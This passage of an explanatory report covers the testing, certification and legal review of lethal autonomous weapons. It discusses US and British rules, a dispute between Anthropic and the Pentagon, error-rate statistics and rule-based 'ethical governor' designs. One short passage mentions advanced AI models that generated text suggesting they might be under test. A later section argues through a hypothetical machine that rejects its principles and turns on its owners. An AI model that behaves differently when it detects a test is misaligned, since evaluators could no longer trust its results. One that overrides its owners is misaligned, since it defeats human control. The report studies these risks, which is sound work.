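The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but by mid-July both chambers had blocked debate on their versions. The House rejected its rule for debate by 198 to 224 on 30 June, and a Senate motion to limit debate on taking up the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House committee's version went less far. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that it included an incident-reporting programme for AI and an update of the policy on autonomy. But Rocco, writing for an advocacy group that favours stronger human oversight, said in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House committee's version did not strengthen it.

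Advocates were still pressing for safeguards in late October, when the Center for American Progress published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is stamped 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the chambers. Negotiators may have changed or dropped the June wording. That wording will become law only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

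The office that would run the tests may also be too small for the job. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's budget request for the year would cut the operational test office's funding by two thirds. This cut is a proposal too, since Congress sets the final budget. But Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. Still, the Senate committee wanted this office to be responsible for testing every lethal autonomous weapon that the bill covers, whichever way the military buys it.

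A lack of money could shift this work to the services that buy the weapons. The director is deliberately independent of them, because a service that has spent years on a munition wants it to pass. But the bill lets the director hand the task to a "designee". With a third of the funds, the director would probably have to do that often, and many of the people with suitable ranges and staff work for the services.

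### The British rules

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, and lawyers at its Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre review weapons at several points during a purchase. Under the procedure the Ministry of Defence published in 2016, they also consider how the law is likely to develop, which is sensible for equipment that may be used for decades.

In November 2024 the ministry published separate rules, Joint Service Publication 936, that cover all military AI. They make named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry, require teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and require higher approval for the riskiest projects. The American directive applies to a class of weapon, so lawyers can argue about whether the munition belongs to it. That argument matters less under the British rules, because they also cover software that only recommends a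 truck to an officer as a target.

British policy is to have "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase is no more precise than the American one. The Ministry of Defence does not publish its weapons reviews either, so outsiders can confirm that Britain has a review procedure, but not what the lawyers concluded about a particular munition or what evidence they had.

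### What developers test, and who decides what is fit for use

A weapons company normally tests a munition in simulation first, then flies it over a range with an inert warhead, and then supports the military's own trials. Its engineers test the recognition software separately on stored images, counting the trucks it misses and the other objects it mistakes for trucks. Little of this is public. Companies advertise range, endurance and payload but treat error rates as commercial or military secrets. Some of that secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew that the munition failed in low sun would attack at dusk, but it also means that a foreign government, a journalist or a court has to rely on the seller's claims.

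Developers of general-purpose AI models publish more, but on other subjects. The "system card" released with a new model typically contains test results on coding, dangerous knowledge and deceptive behaviour. These results don't show how well the model would choose between vehicles on a village road.

In early 2026, a dispute over Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, concerned this kind of fitness. Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and the department used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

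Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. The company offered to work with the department on reliability. Officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, and that existing law and policy already dealt with both. They objected to a supplier having a veto, arguing that a commander in the middle of an operation should not depend on a company's terms of use.

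Both sides had reasonable arguments. A developer often knows about faults that the customer has not found, and can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it cannot do. But governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how a country fights. A company's terms can also change with its management or finances, so they are a poor permanent safeguard, even for people who like the current terms.

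On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another statute.

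Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the dispute to the Senate committee's text, which would bar the department from using autonomous weapons for lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement, whatever a contract allowed. Under that text, Pentagon reviewers and testers would decide whether a model is fit for a weapon, and the developer would have no formal say. That would address the department's objection to a developer's veto. Anthropic's objection was about reliability, and only good tests can address it. Neither side based its public case on tests of Claude in a targeting role.

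### Certifying weapons by their performance

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has proposed making such tests decisive. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Technology and Society*, 2019), she argued that "meaningful human control" over each use is often worth little, and that the world should demand "meaningful human certification" instead.

Cummings used two accidents to argue that a pilot with seconds to decide, too much information and a fear of being shot at does not exercise meaningful control. Cummings concluded that people exercise meaningful control earlier, when they decide which targets to attack and under what conditions. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People controlled every step, and investigators in one inquiry counted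 130 human errors. In 1999 an American guided bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Intelligence staff had supplied the wrong location for a Yugoslav warehouse, and reviewers missed the error.

Under Cummings's proposal, a senior decision-maker would certify that the target is lawful and state the conditions under which it remains so. The manufacturer and the military would certify that the weapon is more likely than a human to identify and engage that target successfully. Against moving or unexpected targets, the weapon would have to be proven "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", including at reacting to surprises and following the rules of engagement. Cummings thought that the Tomahawk cruise missile already met the standard for fixed, well-mapped buildings, and that systems built on machine learning failed the standard for nearly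 all other targets. She also wanted to end the legal protection American weapons manufacturers have when their products cause accidents in battle.

That last demand may be the most practical part, because a manufacturer who has to pay for the burned lorry has a reason to check how the weapon handles lorries before selling it. Testing whether the weapon does better than a person would also have given Anthropic and the Pentagon something to measure.

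However, Cummings conceded that nobody knew how to certify autonomous weapons. Engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify an object, so they did not know which tests would expose its errors. She gave the example of software that recognised a school bus in a normal position but not when it lay on its side. Vision software has improved enormously since 2019, so this failure is weak evidence about today's systems. Her concession is less dated, because testers cannot work out from better average accuracy which scene the software will misread next.

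Certification would not remove the need for human control. A weapon that outperformed soldiers on a desert range would be certified for similar conditions, and someone would still have to judge whether a village road at dusk is similar enough. Cummings gives this job to the person who certifies the target, so in practice the proposal moves human control to an earlier moment. People can still approve the wrong target at that point, as the embassy bombing shows. The guided bomb hit the building it was aimed at, and even a perfectly certified weapon would have done the same.

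### What each check examines

| Check | What people examine | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | The weapon's nature, effects and intended use | Mainly design and performance, from others' data |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Plans, test results, training, legal clearance | Mainly human procedure |
| Operational tests | Successes and failures in staged conditions | Performance |
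| British AI rules | Responsible officers, risk assessments, approvals | Human procedure |
| Proposed incident repository | Failures and near misses in service | Performance, and operators' mistakes |
| Proposed records of attacks | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions | Procedure and performance, possibly reasons |
| Cummings's certification | Results compared with those of people | Performance |

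Only the proposed records come close to establishing the causal claim that the munition behaves as it does because of the facts that matter in law, and how close they come depends on the software. If engineers wrote explicit rules, a log might contain "outline matches, heat matches, inside area", and those entries record why the munition attacked. If they instead trained a neural network on thousands of pictures, the log may hold an image and a confidence score of 0.94. An investigator can't tell from the score whether the network responded to the truck, the dust behind it, or a warm engine.

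Before a munition enters service, reviewers could examine whether raised hands affect its behavior, since the Senate text requires officials to check that a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. But they could accept a low rate of wrong strikes as sufficient evidence. To find out, testers would have to stage the same surrender twice, once with the engine cold and once with it running. The American and British rules allow this test but do not require it.

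## Why is predicting the system's behaviour not enough?

Commanders and lawyers need predictability, which is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do and with what effects. But a weapon that people could predict perfectly might still break the norms that bind a soldier. A manufacturer could reasonably ask why anyone should pay to stage the same surrender twice. If long testing shows that the munition almost never attacks the wrong people, it may not seem to matter whether the raised hands or the cold engine stopped it from attacking. However, even predictability is harder to get than a good test record suggests.

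### Where the surprises come from

Predictability differs from reliability, which is how consistently a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) illustrates the difference with landmines. A good mine is highly reliable, because it explodes whenever enough weight presses on it, but the person who lays it cannot predict who will step on it or when.

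Engineers call a system non-deterministic if it can act differently when the same situation occurs twice. Programs that generate text are usually non-deterministic because they choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce two different answers. Target-recognition software mostly does not choose its answers at random. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that a trained network returns the most likely answer given the examples it learned from. That answer is an estimate, but two identical images will normally get the same score.

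The munition's camera never records two identical images, because dust drifts past, the airframe shakes, and the road shimmers in the heat. If the software attacks at a score of 0.90, the same truck might get 0.91 on one pass and 0.89 on the next. An engineer who compares the images will call the program deterministic because its inputs differed, but a commander who has seen only the same truck and two different outcomes will disagree.

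Learning can also change a system after its tests. The ICRC mentions a chatbot that soon produced extremist views because it kept learning from the people who talked to it. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that engineers fix the parameters of nearly all machine-learning systems before release. Few real systems therefore fit the common view, repeated by Hua (2020) in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, that machine-learning systems are unpredictable by definition because they learn constantly. However, when engineers release an update, the commander has a different weapon from the one that passed the tests.

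Even unchanged software can meet conditions unlike those in which engineers trained or tested it, a difference known as distribution shift. A network still returns an answer when its input is far from its training examples, and the answer may come with a high confidence score. Sometimes the missing information is local. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* imagines a weapon that fires on a house as a suspected sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. Nobody had thought to program in what soldiers who had fought in the area would have known, that glare from a nearby glass building spoiled the view from that side of the street at the hours when patrols came by.

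An enemy will look for such gaps. Researchers have made image-recognition software misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting a few small stickers on the stop sign. The ICRC notes that people would try such tricks constantly in war, and would have much stronger motives.

Finally, machines can affect one another in ways people don't expect. Suppose one munition hits an army truck, and the burning wreck warms the side of a civilian lorry stuck behind it. A second munition's sensors then detect the outline and heat of a target, although both munitions have worked as their makers intended. A swarm of hundreds can produce far more such combinations than anyone can list. Hua adds that operators can also cause surprises, because some trust a machine too much and others interfere when its choice looks odd. She would have testers vary the operators as well as the terrain and weather.

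### Simple rules can surprise people too

A weapon can do something its operator did not intend even without artificial intelligence. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) includes an example in evidence from Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She had heard it from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. Two navy pilots held an exercise while moving their aircraft to another base. One selected the tube that held a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft had a simple automatic system that switched to another tube if something blocked the selected one. The system switched tubes, and the pilot launched a live missile.

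The rule was fixed and made sense in combat. Anyone who knew the rule, the state of the tubes and what was in them could have predicted the launch, but nobody put these facts together in time. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but there may be nobody who knows the input or has worked out the output beforehand.

The ICRC distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing how a weapon works, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing what will result from using it. Its example is a loitering munition that attacks only sources of one type of radar signal. The user knows exactly what the munition will attack in general, but not what will result from using it in a particular case. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because something in its surroundings triggers it.

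The effects of an attack can also be predictable when the system's behaviour is not. An engineer may have no idea which of five wrecked trucks in an empty training area the munition will attack, but can predict that it will only damage a wreck. A commander weighing up civilian harm has to anticipate effects, and understanding the software helps with that only if the commander also understands the conditions where the weapon will be used.

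### How much a clean record proves

Because nobody can list every situation, testers sample some and estimate how often the weapon fails. The arithmetic is simple and rather discouraging.

Suppose the munition wrongly attacks in a share *p* of its encounters with people or vehicles it should spare. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large *p* could plausibly be. By convention, they set the limit at the value of *p* that would give a 5% chance of no failures, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The limit is therefore roughly *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

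The table applies the rule to a munition that meets 100 civilian lorries or surrendering crews over its time in service.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one wrong attack in 100 encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | almost certain |
| 300 | about 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1% |

Three hundred trials without a failure do not rule out a weapon that will more likely than not attack somebody it should have spared. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten staged surrenders a day. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. If engineers then correct the fault, they have new software and strictly speaking should start the trials again.

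Small error rates add up in ordinary industry as well. Stadelmann and colleagues describe inspection software that classifies 95% of single images correctly. If a large item takes 30 images to inspect, the chance of at least one mistake is 78.5%. Their calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but an odd reflection could spoil several images at once.

It is just as important for trials on the test range to be independent. Thirty frames of one truck from a single pass don't count as thirty trials, and flying ten copies of the munition over the same truck doesn't count as ten. Identical copies create a different problem in service. If a hundred soldiers each misjudge one vehicle in a hundred, they will mostly misjudge different vehicles, and a comrade may catch the mistake, whereas a hundred copies of one program will tend to misjudge the same vehicle. The average number of errors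 may be no higher, but the errors come in clusters, and a second munition is no use as a check on the first.

The rule also doesn't cover conditions that the testers did not sample. Suppose the range's safety rules require every crew to switch off the engine before standing beside the truck. A munition whose software ignores trucks with cold engines will then spare every crew, and running 300,000 trials instead of 300 would not reveal the flaw. If each trial instead has a 1 in 200 chance of including a running engine, there is still a 22% chance that 300 trials will include none, and the testers will then approve a weapon that kills everyone who surrenders with the engine on. An enemy can also cause failures deliberately. Once somebody discovers a paint pattern that defeats the software, a failure that occurred once in a million trials can occur every day.

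Simulation allows many more test runs, but a simulator includes only the variations its designers thought of. The ICRC points out that building an accurate simulator requires knowing all the critical scenarios, and that checking it against reality is itself a testing problem, possibly an endless one.

### What the House of Lords heard, and what has changed since

In March 2023, Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that it was not clear there were "any proven effective methods for testing non-deterministic" systems. He meant systems that are less predictable and more adaptable. The same test may give different results each time it is run, test conditions differ from those on the battlefield, and data or algorithms may change after deployment.

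Varying results are the least serious of these problems, because statisticians can deal with them by running more trials, and the rule of three works for a random system as well as for a fixed one. The difference between the range and the battlefield is more serious, because more trials on the range won't remove it. In its report that December, the committee added that real-world data for training such weapons are scarce and often poor, and that a military may be unable to inspect the data behind a model it bought.

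The ministry conceded much of this. According to Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), the ministry acknowledged that operators could not be confident in an AI system without rigorous testing, and that a change in the operating environment might require new tests. The peers had also asked for thresholds that would trigger a new legal review of weapons that keep learning. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepted that reviews would have to adapt and that "material changes" would justify another one, but it did not set a threshold.

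Since then there have been more proposals than proven methods. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, May 2025) is a policy note written for a commission set up by the Dutch government. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), draws on an industry with much more test data. Hidden faults in self-driving cars appeared only on real roads, so the paper warns against relying on simulation alone. It recommends physical test ranges for AI and standard evaluation protocols, which suggests that much of the basic infrastructure for testing was still missing.

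In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a minimum for each use. He would have testers work through a complete list of everything that can make an AI system perform badly, from bias and corrupted software to enemy hacking and deception by the AI itself. Such a list would be valuable, but it cannot be complete because it would leave out dangers nobody has thought of.

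Boothby's list rightly includes deception, because people can learn little from testing a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. During tests, some advanced general-purpose AI models have generated text saying that they might be under test.

### What a forecast leaves out

Suppose the testers overcame all of this and knew for certain that the munition attacks any truck of the right make with a warm engine. They could then predict that it would attack a crew that surrendered with the engine running, which would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Similarly, everybody can predict that a landmine will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier, and this is one of the main objections to landmines.

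People can be hard to predict and still keep to their norms. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from the former US soldier Paul Scharre about his time in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. A machine built to apply the law of targeting might have classed her as a fighter, but the team did not shoot her. An outsider could not have predicted whether the men would hide, move or call for help, and probably no briefing had covered such a situation. But anyone who knew them could have been fairly sure that they would not kill her.

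That sort of confidence does not come from a count of previous encounters with goatherds. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, describe two types of trust. The first depends only on judging someone or something predictable or reliable, so it can apply to any artefact, such as a bridge. The second, as *Principles into Practice* summarises it, involves understanding the underlying values, beliefs and dispositions. It lets an officer send a soldier into a situation that neither has seen before.

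Any forecast about an untested case relies on some idea of what governs the system, even if the forecaster has never stated it. People test some cases and assume that the others are similar, and this assumption is only as good as their knowledge of which similarities affect the system's behaviour. Software that responds to engine heat, for example, does not group surrenders as a person would. If somebody could directly predict the munition's behaviour in every possible case, they would know whether it ever attacks a surrendering crew without needing to know its reasons, but nobody predicts every case this way.

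Stadelmann and colleagues give an example of how tests can support a wrong conclusion. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy, he is my son", although the boy's father is someone else. The surgeon is the boy's mother, and people who assume that surgeons are men get stuck. A language model received a version that stated that the surgeon was the boy's father. It still answered that the surgeon was the mother, and explained that the riddle plays on assumptions about men and surgeons. An examiner who had used only the usual version would have marked the model right every time, and might have concluded that it based its answer on what the question said. Newer models may well pass this test, but an examiner could just as easily make the same mistake with them.

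The same can happen with a weapon or the person using it. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a military building. She holds fire because her data feed, which has always been accurate, shows civilians walking past. The enemy has faked the feed to protect the building, but real civilians happen to be walking past too. She made the right decision, and anyone would have predicted it from her record, but the real civilians had no influence on it. If the enemy next fakes an empty street, she will fire even if civilians are there.

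Boothby asks whether good test results can justify using a system that may be "reaching those right answers for wrong reasons" and may later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences. He adds that people can learn from a human's mistakes more readily than from an AI system's. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, likewise sets two separate requirements for military AI, that it do what people expect and that it do so for intelligible reasons. Test results help people predict what a system will do, but finding out its reasons takes other methods, such as counterfactual tests, which compare two cases that differ in one feature.

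### Narrow missions and the law's own demand for foresight

Militaries can deal with these problems in practice by using the weapon only in simple environments. The ICRC accepts that limiting an autonomous system's task, area and operating time makes the consequences of its use more predictable, and that prediction is generally easier in the air and at sea than on land. A ship's missile defences can work well even if nobody fully understands how they classify targets. If the crew may lawfully destroy any object that could trigger an attack, it does no harm for the system to select a target for the wrong reason.

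This answer works well for some weapons but poorly for the munition over the village road. Closing the road to civilians would protect the lorry driver, but not the truck crew with their hands up or the wounded under the canvas. Soldiers can surrender wherever they are, even in an empty desert. So the limits make prediction good enough mainly when they exclude people altogether, as when a weapon is used only against incoming missiles, or when some other precaution protects those who are hors de combat.

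The legal scholar Alan Schuller has proposed a legal standard based on prediction. As Hua describes it, people must be able to reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with IHL, but they don't have to predict everything else it does or approve each attack. Schuller thinks near-certainty is unattainable, but that any standard lower than his would encourage operators to blame the computer. Hua largely agrees, but argues that developers should also make compliance as probable as is feasible, because the law forbids any harm that military necessity does not require.

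Schuller is right that people can foresee a result without foreseeing the steps. Hua's main example of machine learning is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and came to play far better than any human. Spectators could predict that it would win even though they could not predict its moves. Hua hopes that a weapon trained in a similar way might find lawful options that a commander would overlook.

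But the comparison also shows why compliance is harder to predict than a win at Go. The rules of Go are complete, nobody disputes who has won, and the program practised the same game that it later played against people. None of this is true on the village road. To say that a weapon will probably comply there, a lawyer has to assume that new cases will resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter to the software. Schuller's standard is sensible, but test scores alone can't meet it except in places where few mistakes are possible.

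The law still requires prediction. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot weigh the expected civilian harm or take sensible precautions, and states are still arguing over how a treaty should express this requirement. The International Court of Justice raised a related concern about nuclear weapons in 1996, noting that nobody can contain their destructive force in space or time. Combatants generally answer for consequences they could reasonably foresee, Hua explains, so if a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could have expected, there may be no one to convict. Even a commander who better understood a weapon's reasons would still have to predict what it would do on a particular road at a particular hour.

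### Bellaby's dilemma

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that a machine that considered norms as a thoughtful person does would be less predictable, because it could handle cases that its makers never imagined. That ability is also why one might hope such a machine would solve the problem.

Bellaby, who teaches politics at the University of Sheffield, distinguishes an "autonomous" weapon from a machine with autonomy. The autonomous weapon acts without supervision, but only within limits that its programmers set. When it meets a case between the ones they provided for, it extrapolates, and the further it gets from those cases, the more likely it is to do something nobody wanted. Its owners are still responsible for decisions that they could neither control nor reasonably predict.

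A machine with real autonomy could examine its own principles and reject them. Bellaby argues that such a machine would have no family or homeland, and so no natural reason to prefer its own side. It might give the lives of enemy soldiers the same weight as those of its owners, and conclude that killing its owners would do less harm overall. It might also decide that hunger or global warming was a more urgent threat than the enemy. An army could not use a weapon that was free to reach these conclusions. In 2021, Bellaby thought the technology was a very long way off. AI has advanced very quickly since then, but the argument does not depend on when such machines arrive.

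Armies, however, already rely on agents who can disagree with them. A soldier can always refuse an order, and must refuse an order to shoot prisoners. Officers accept this because most soldiers grew up among people much like themselves and usually reach familiar conclusions when they reflect. Bellaby's machine is alarming more because it lacks such a background than because it can reflect.

Bellaby also sets a very strict standard for autonomy. The machine must be able to revise every principle it has, including its methods for revising them. Hardly any soldier does that. A sergeant who refuses to kill prisoners is probably applying a rule that he or she would never think of giving up. Engineers might aim for a machine with the same limited freedom, able to refuse an order but not to reconsider the ban on killing prisoners. Bellaby would presumably reply that this machine is still following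 its programming and that its makers are still to blame for what it does. That is a fair point about responsibility, but such a machine would be much easier to predict than the one that turns on its owners.

Even so, part of the dilemma remains, because a commander cannot fully count on a machine to carry out an order it is able to refuse. A munition that could refuse to attack the surrendering crew because it had some understanding of surrender, rather than a fixed block, might one day refuse to attack a crew that was only stretching. Armies accept that risk with soldiers partly because they have no choice, but they can choose between munitions, and a buyer may well prefer the model that always fires.

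## Can a soldier's norms be built into a machine?

To build the norms into any munition, engineers can write explicit rules that software checks before each shot, or they can train a system on examples or written principles until it behaves as the norms require. Researchers were building prototypes with written rules in the 2000s. Experiments on whether trained language models apply the law of war are mostly much newer, and some of their results are odd.

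### A veto before the shot

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe the best-known design with written rules, and a prototype that they ran on a simulated drone. They named the "ethical governor" after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and works as follows:

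1. The drone's control software proposes an attack. In the prototype, it proposed one against every enemy target it identified.
2. Perception software turns sensor readings into short statements, such as "target is inside the kill zone", and gives a certainty for its identification of the target. The governor blocks the attack if the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission.
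3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, and a single match blocks the attack. Some prohibitions come from the law of war, and changing those takes special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for that mission.
4. The governor looks for an obligation. At least one active rule, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", has to require the attack, or the governor blocks it.
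5. The governor estimates collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected death and destruction. If even that is too much for a target of this importance, it tries a weaker weapon.
6. If no combination is acceptable, the governor vetoes the attack. Otherwise the drone fires.

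In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applied and the governor vetoed the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, and permitted the attack although the blast might kill the people in the taxi. Arkin and colleagues use the same scene as the test case in their later DARPA-funded project and plan to simulate many variants of it.

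The governor is stricter than the law because it allows an attack only when a rule requires one. It is also cruder. The law left Orwell free to spare the man holding up his trousers, but a weapon with a governor attacks whenever a rule requires it, nothing forbids it and the estimated damage is acceptable.

### The truck crew and the governor

Suppose the munition over the village road has a governor with a prohibition on attacking a vehicle when people who have surrendered are within the blast radius. The control software proposes an attack on the parked army truck, which the perception software has identified with a certainty of 0.97, above the threshold of 0.90. If the perception software also produces the statement "people near the target have surrendered", the prohibition matches and the governor blocks the attack, whether the engine is warm or cold. The munition has then done what the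 law requires, and its log shows which rule stopped it.

But if the perception software has no category for raised hands, it never produces that statement. No prohibition matches, the order to attack military trucks creates the obligation to attack, and estimated collateral damage is zero because no civilians are nearby. The governor permits the attack and the crew die, even though the rules were right and the software applied them correctly.

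Engineers could instead have the governor permit an attack only if the perception software has established that nobody nearby has surrendered. If the software had no category for surrender, the governor would block the attack. The munition would rightly hold its fire whenever it could not tell. But if its perception was poor, it would hardly ever fire, and the army would soon want to relax the rule. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan acknowledged that their approach depends on perception. They called accurate identification of targets despite the fog of war a "major assumption" of their research, but believed that engineers would eventually achieve it.

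### Checking the mission before launch

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and their industry partners apply written rules earlier, to the plan for the whole mission. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes their method, Ethical Control, which grew out of two decades of work with robots, including sea trials of unmanned submarines. People write the mission in a formal language as a flow chart of goals, and each goal has three exits. The vehicle takes the "succeed" exit when it has finished, the "fail" exit when it can no longer finish, and the "constraint" exit when it detects that carrying on would break an ethical or legal limit. The constraint exit is separate from the fail exit because the two often lead to different next steps. A munition with a dead engine should abort, whereas one that finds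 a surrendering crew might search for another target or consult its commander.

Software then translates the flow chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a mission and how they relate. The ontology records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which violations it can identify before they happen. A program can use the ontology to check that no route through the flow chart breaks a constraint and that at least one route might complete the mission. Commanders can read the chart too, because it follows the division of work on a ship, where the captain sets goals and the crew carry out the steps.

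This check covers the plan but not what happens when the robot carries it out. Brutzman and colleagues leave the signs of an imminent violation out of the model and assume that the robot can recognise one. For the truck crew, somebody would have to enter "this munition can identify surrender" in the ontology, and the check would pass even if this were false. Requiring the entry is still useful because a reviewer can ask for evidence. However, the ontology language allows for missing facts. If a rule requires a vehicle that can identify surrender and nobody has listed one, the program may infer that one exists instead of reporting a gap. Brutzman and colleagues know that the language can add unwanted things this way and are trying another one.

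### Schieman's three difficulties

Even a machine with perfect perception would need someone to write its rules. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that people underestimate how hard rules are to follow because they follow them so easily themselves, and identifies three difficulties.

Rules differ in how concrete they are. Anyone who understands "Stay inside the ten square kilometres" knows how to apply it, but "Spare civilians" is abstract and implies countless smaller rules that nobody has written down. Rules also differ in whether they require, forbid or only permit something. The commander above the village road has a boundary to respect, a ban on attacking the wounded, and permission to attack army trucks. The 2009 governor has only prohibitions and obligations, so its programmers have to turn the permission into an order or leave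 it out.

Words also change meaning with context. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that the whole rule depends on the word "reasonable", and that communities differ over what it covers. If the munition's camera shows a truck with a canvas cover, a second pass to look for stretchers is surely reasonable when there is plenty of fuel. A tenth pass probably isn't, and under anti-aircraft fire even the second may be too much to ask. A programmer would have to decide in advance what counts as reasonable in each situation.

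Finally, following one rule can mean reasoning over many others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, and a US Army manual of 1956 extended it to putting a price on an enemy's head, an extension nobody could infer from the sentence alone. Schieman's other case resembles the third vehicle on the village road, the truck carrying wounded soldiers without a red cross. The Geneva Conventions establish the red cross and red crescent as signs that protect medical vehicles. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A soldier who glimpses a stretcher in one must reconcile that permission with the purpose of the red cross and with the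 protection of the wounded, which does not depend on any sign.

Schieman's cases show why a list of correct rules falls well short of a soldier's knowledge of the law. He does not claim that machines can never have such knowledge, since human brains have it.

### No common unit for deaths and advantage

Proportionality would be a problem even if the software understood every word. Suppose it could predict the civilian harm from an attack, *H*, and the military advantage, *A*. It would still have to decide whether *H* was excessive, meaning greater than *k* × *A*, where *k* is the civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The law does not provide a value for *k*, and nobody has a unit for *A*. The number of trucks destroyed can't serve as that unit, because one more truck may be worth almost nothing or may have been carrying the enemy's last fuel.

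Even *H* is hard to measure. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) scored five types of civilian target and five "dual-use" types, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Each score is the expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks in the previous ten years. A bridge scored 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210. The scores don't account for the time of day or any warning, and Drinkall uses them only to compare choices. American commanders have also used casualty estimates, but to determine who had to approve a strike. Drinkall cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes with an estimate of 35 went as high as the Secretary of Defense, who still had to decide whether the target justified the expected casualties.

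The 2009 governor uses a table instead of a formula.

| Importance of the target | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

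Arkin, Ulam and Duncan stress that these values are hypothetical. A table like this needs no common unit because it lists the acceptable combinations, but whoever fills it in has already done the weighing. If someone then rates a convoy as a 3 instead of a 2, an attack with medium damage becomes permissible, although nothing on the ground has changed.

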